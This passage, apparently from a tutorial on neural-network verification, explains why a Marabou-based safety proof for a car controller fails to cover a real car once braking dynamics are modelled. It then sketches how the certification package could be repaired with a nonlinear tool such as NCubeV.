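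Rounding is easy to allow for. If it changes the speed by at most 0.001 metres per second, the predicted position changes by at most 0.0005 metres. The engineer can use Marabou to show that p + 0.5v ≤ 0.0005 is impossible. For positions of 1 centimetre or more, the proof succeeds because the left-hand side is always at least 0.01, well above 0.0005.

The authority should still reject this package, because the measurements would contradict the model. From 2 metres away, the network first chooses a speed of 1.9 metres per second towards the wall, and half a second later it chooses 0.95. In the model, this change is instant. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.19 seconds to slow down and travels about 9 centimetres further than the model predicts. The car may well be safe with such a cautious network, but the theorem does not cover this car.

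To repair the package, the engineer has to add braking to the plant model and prove a new envelope. The new envelope's test will contain the square of the speed, so she would need a tool such as NCubeV for the network proof, and the package would no longer have a certificate for that proof.
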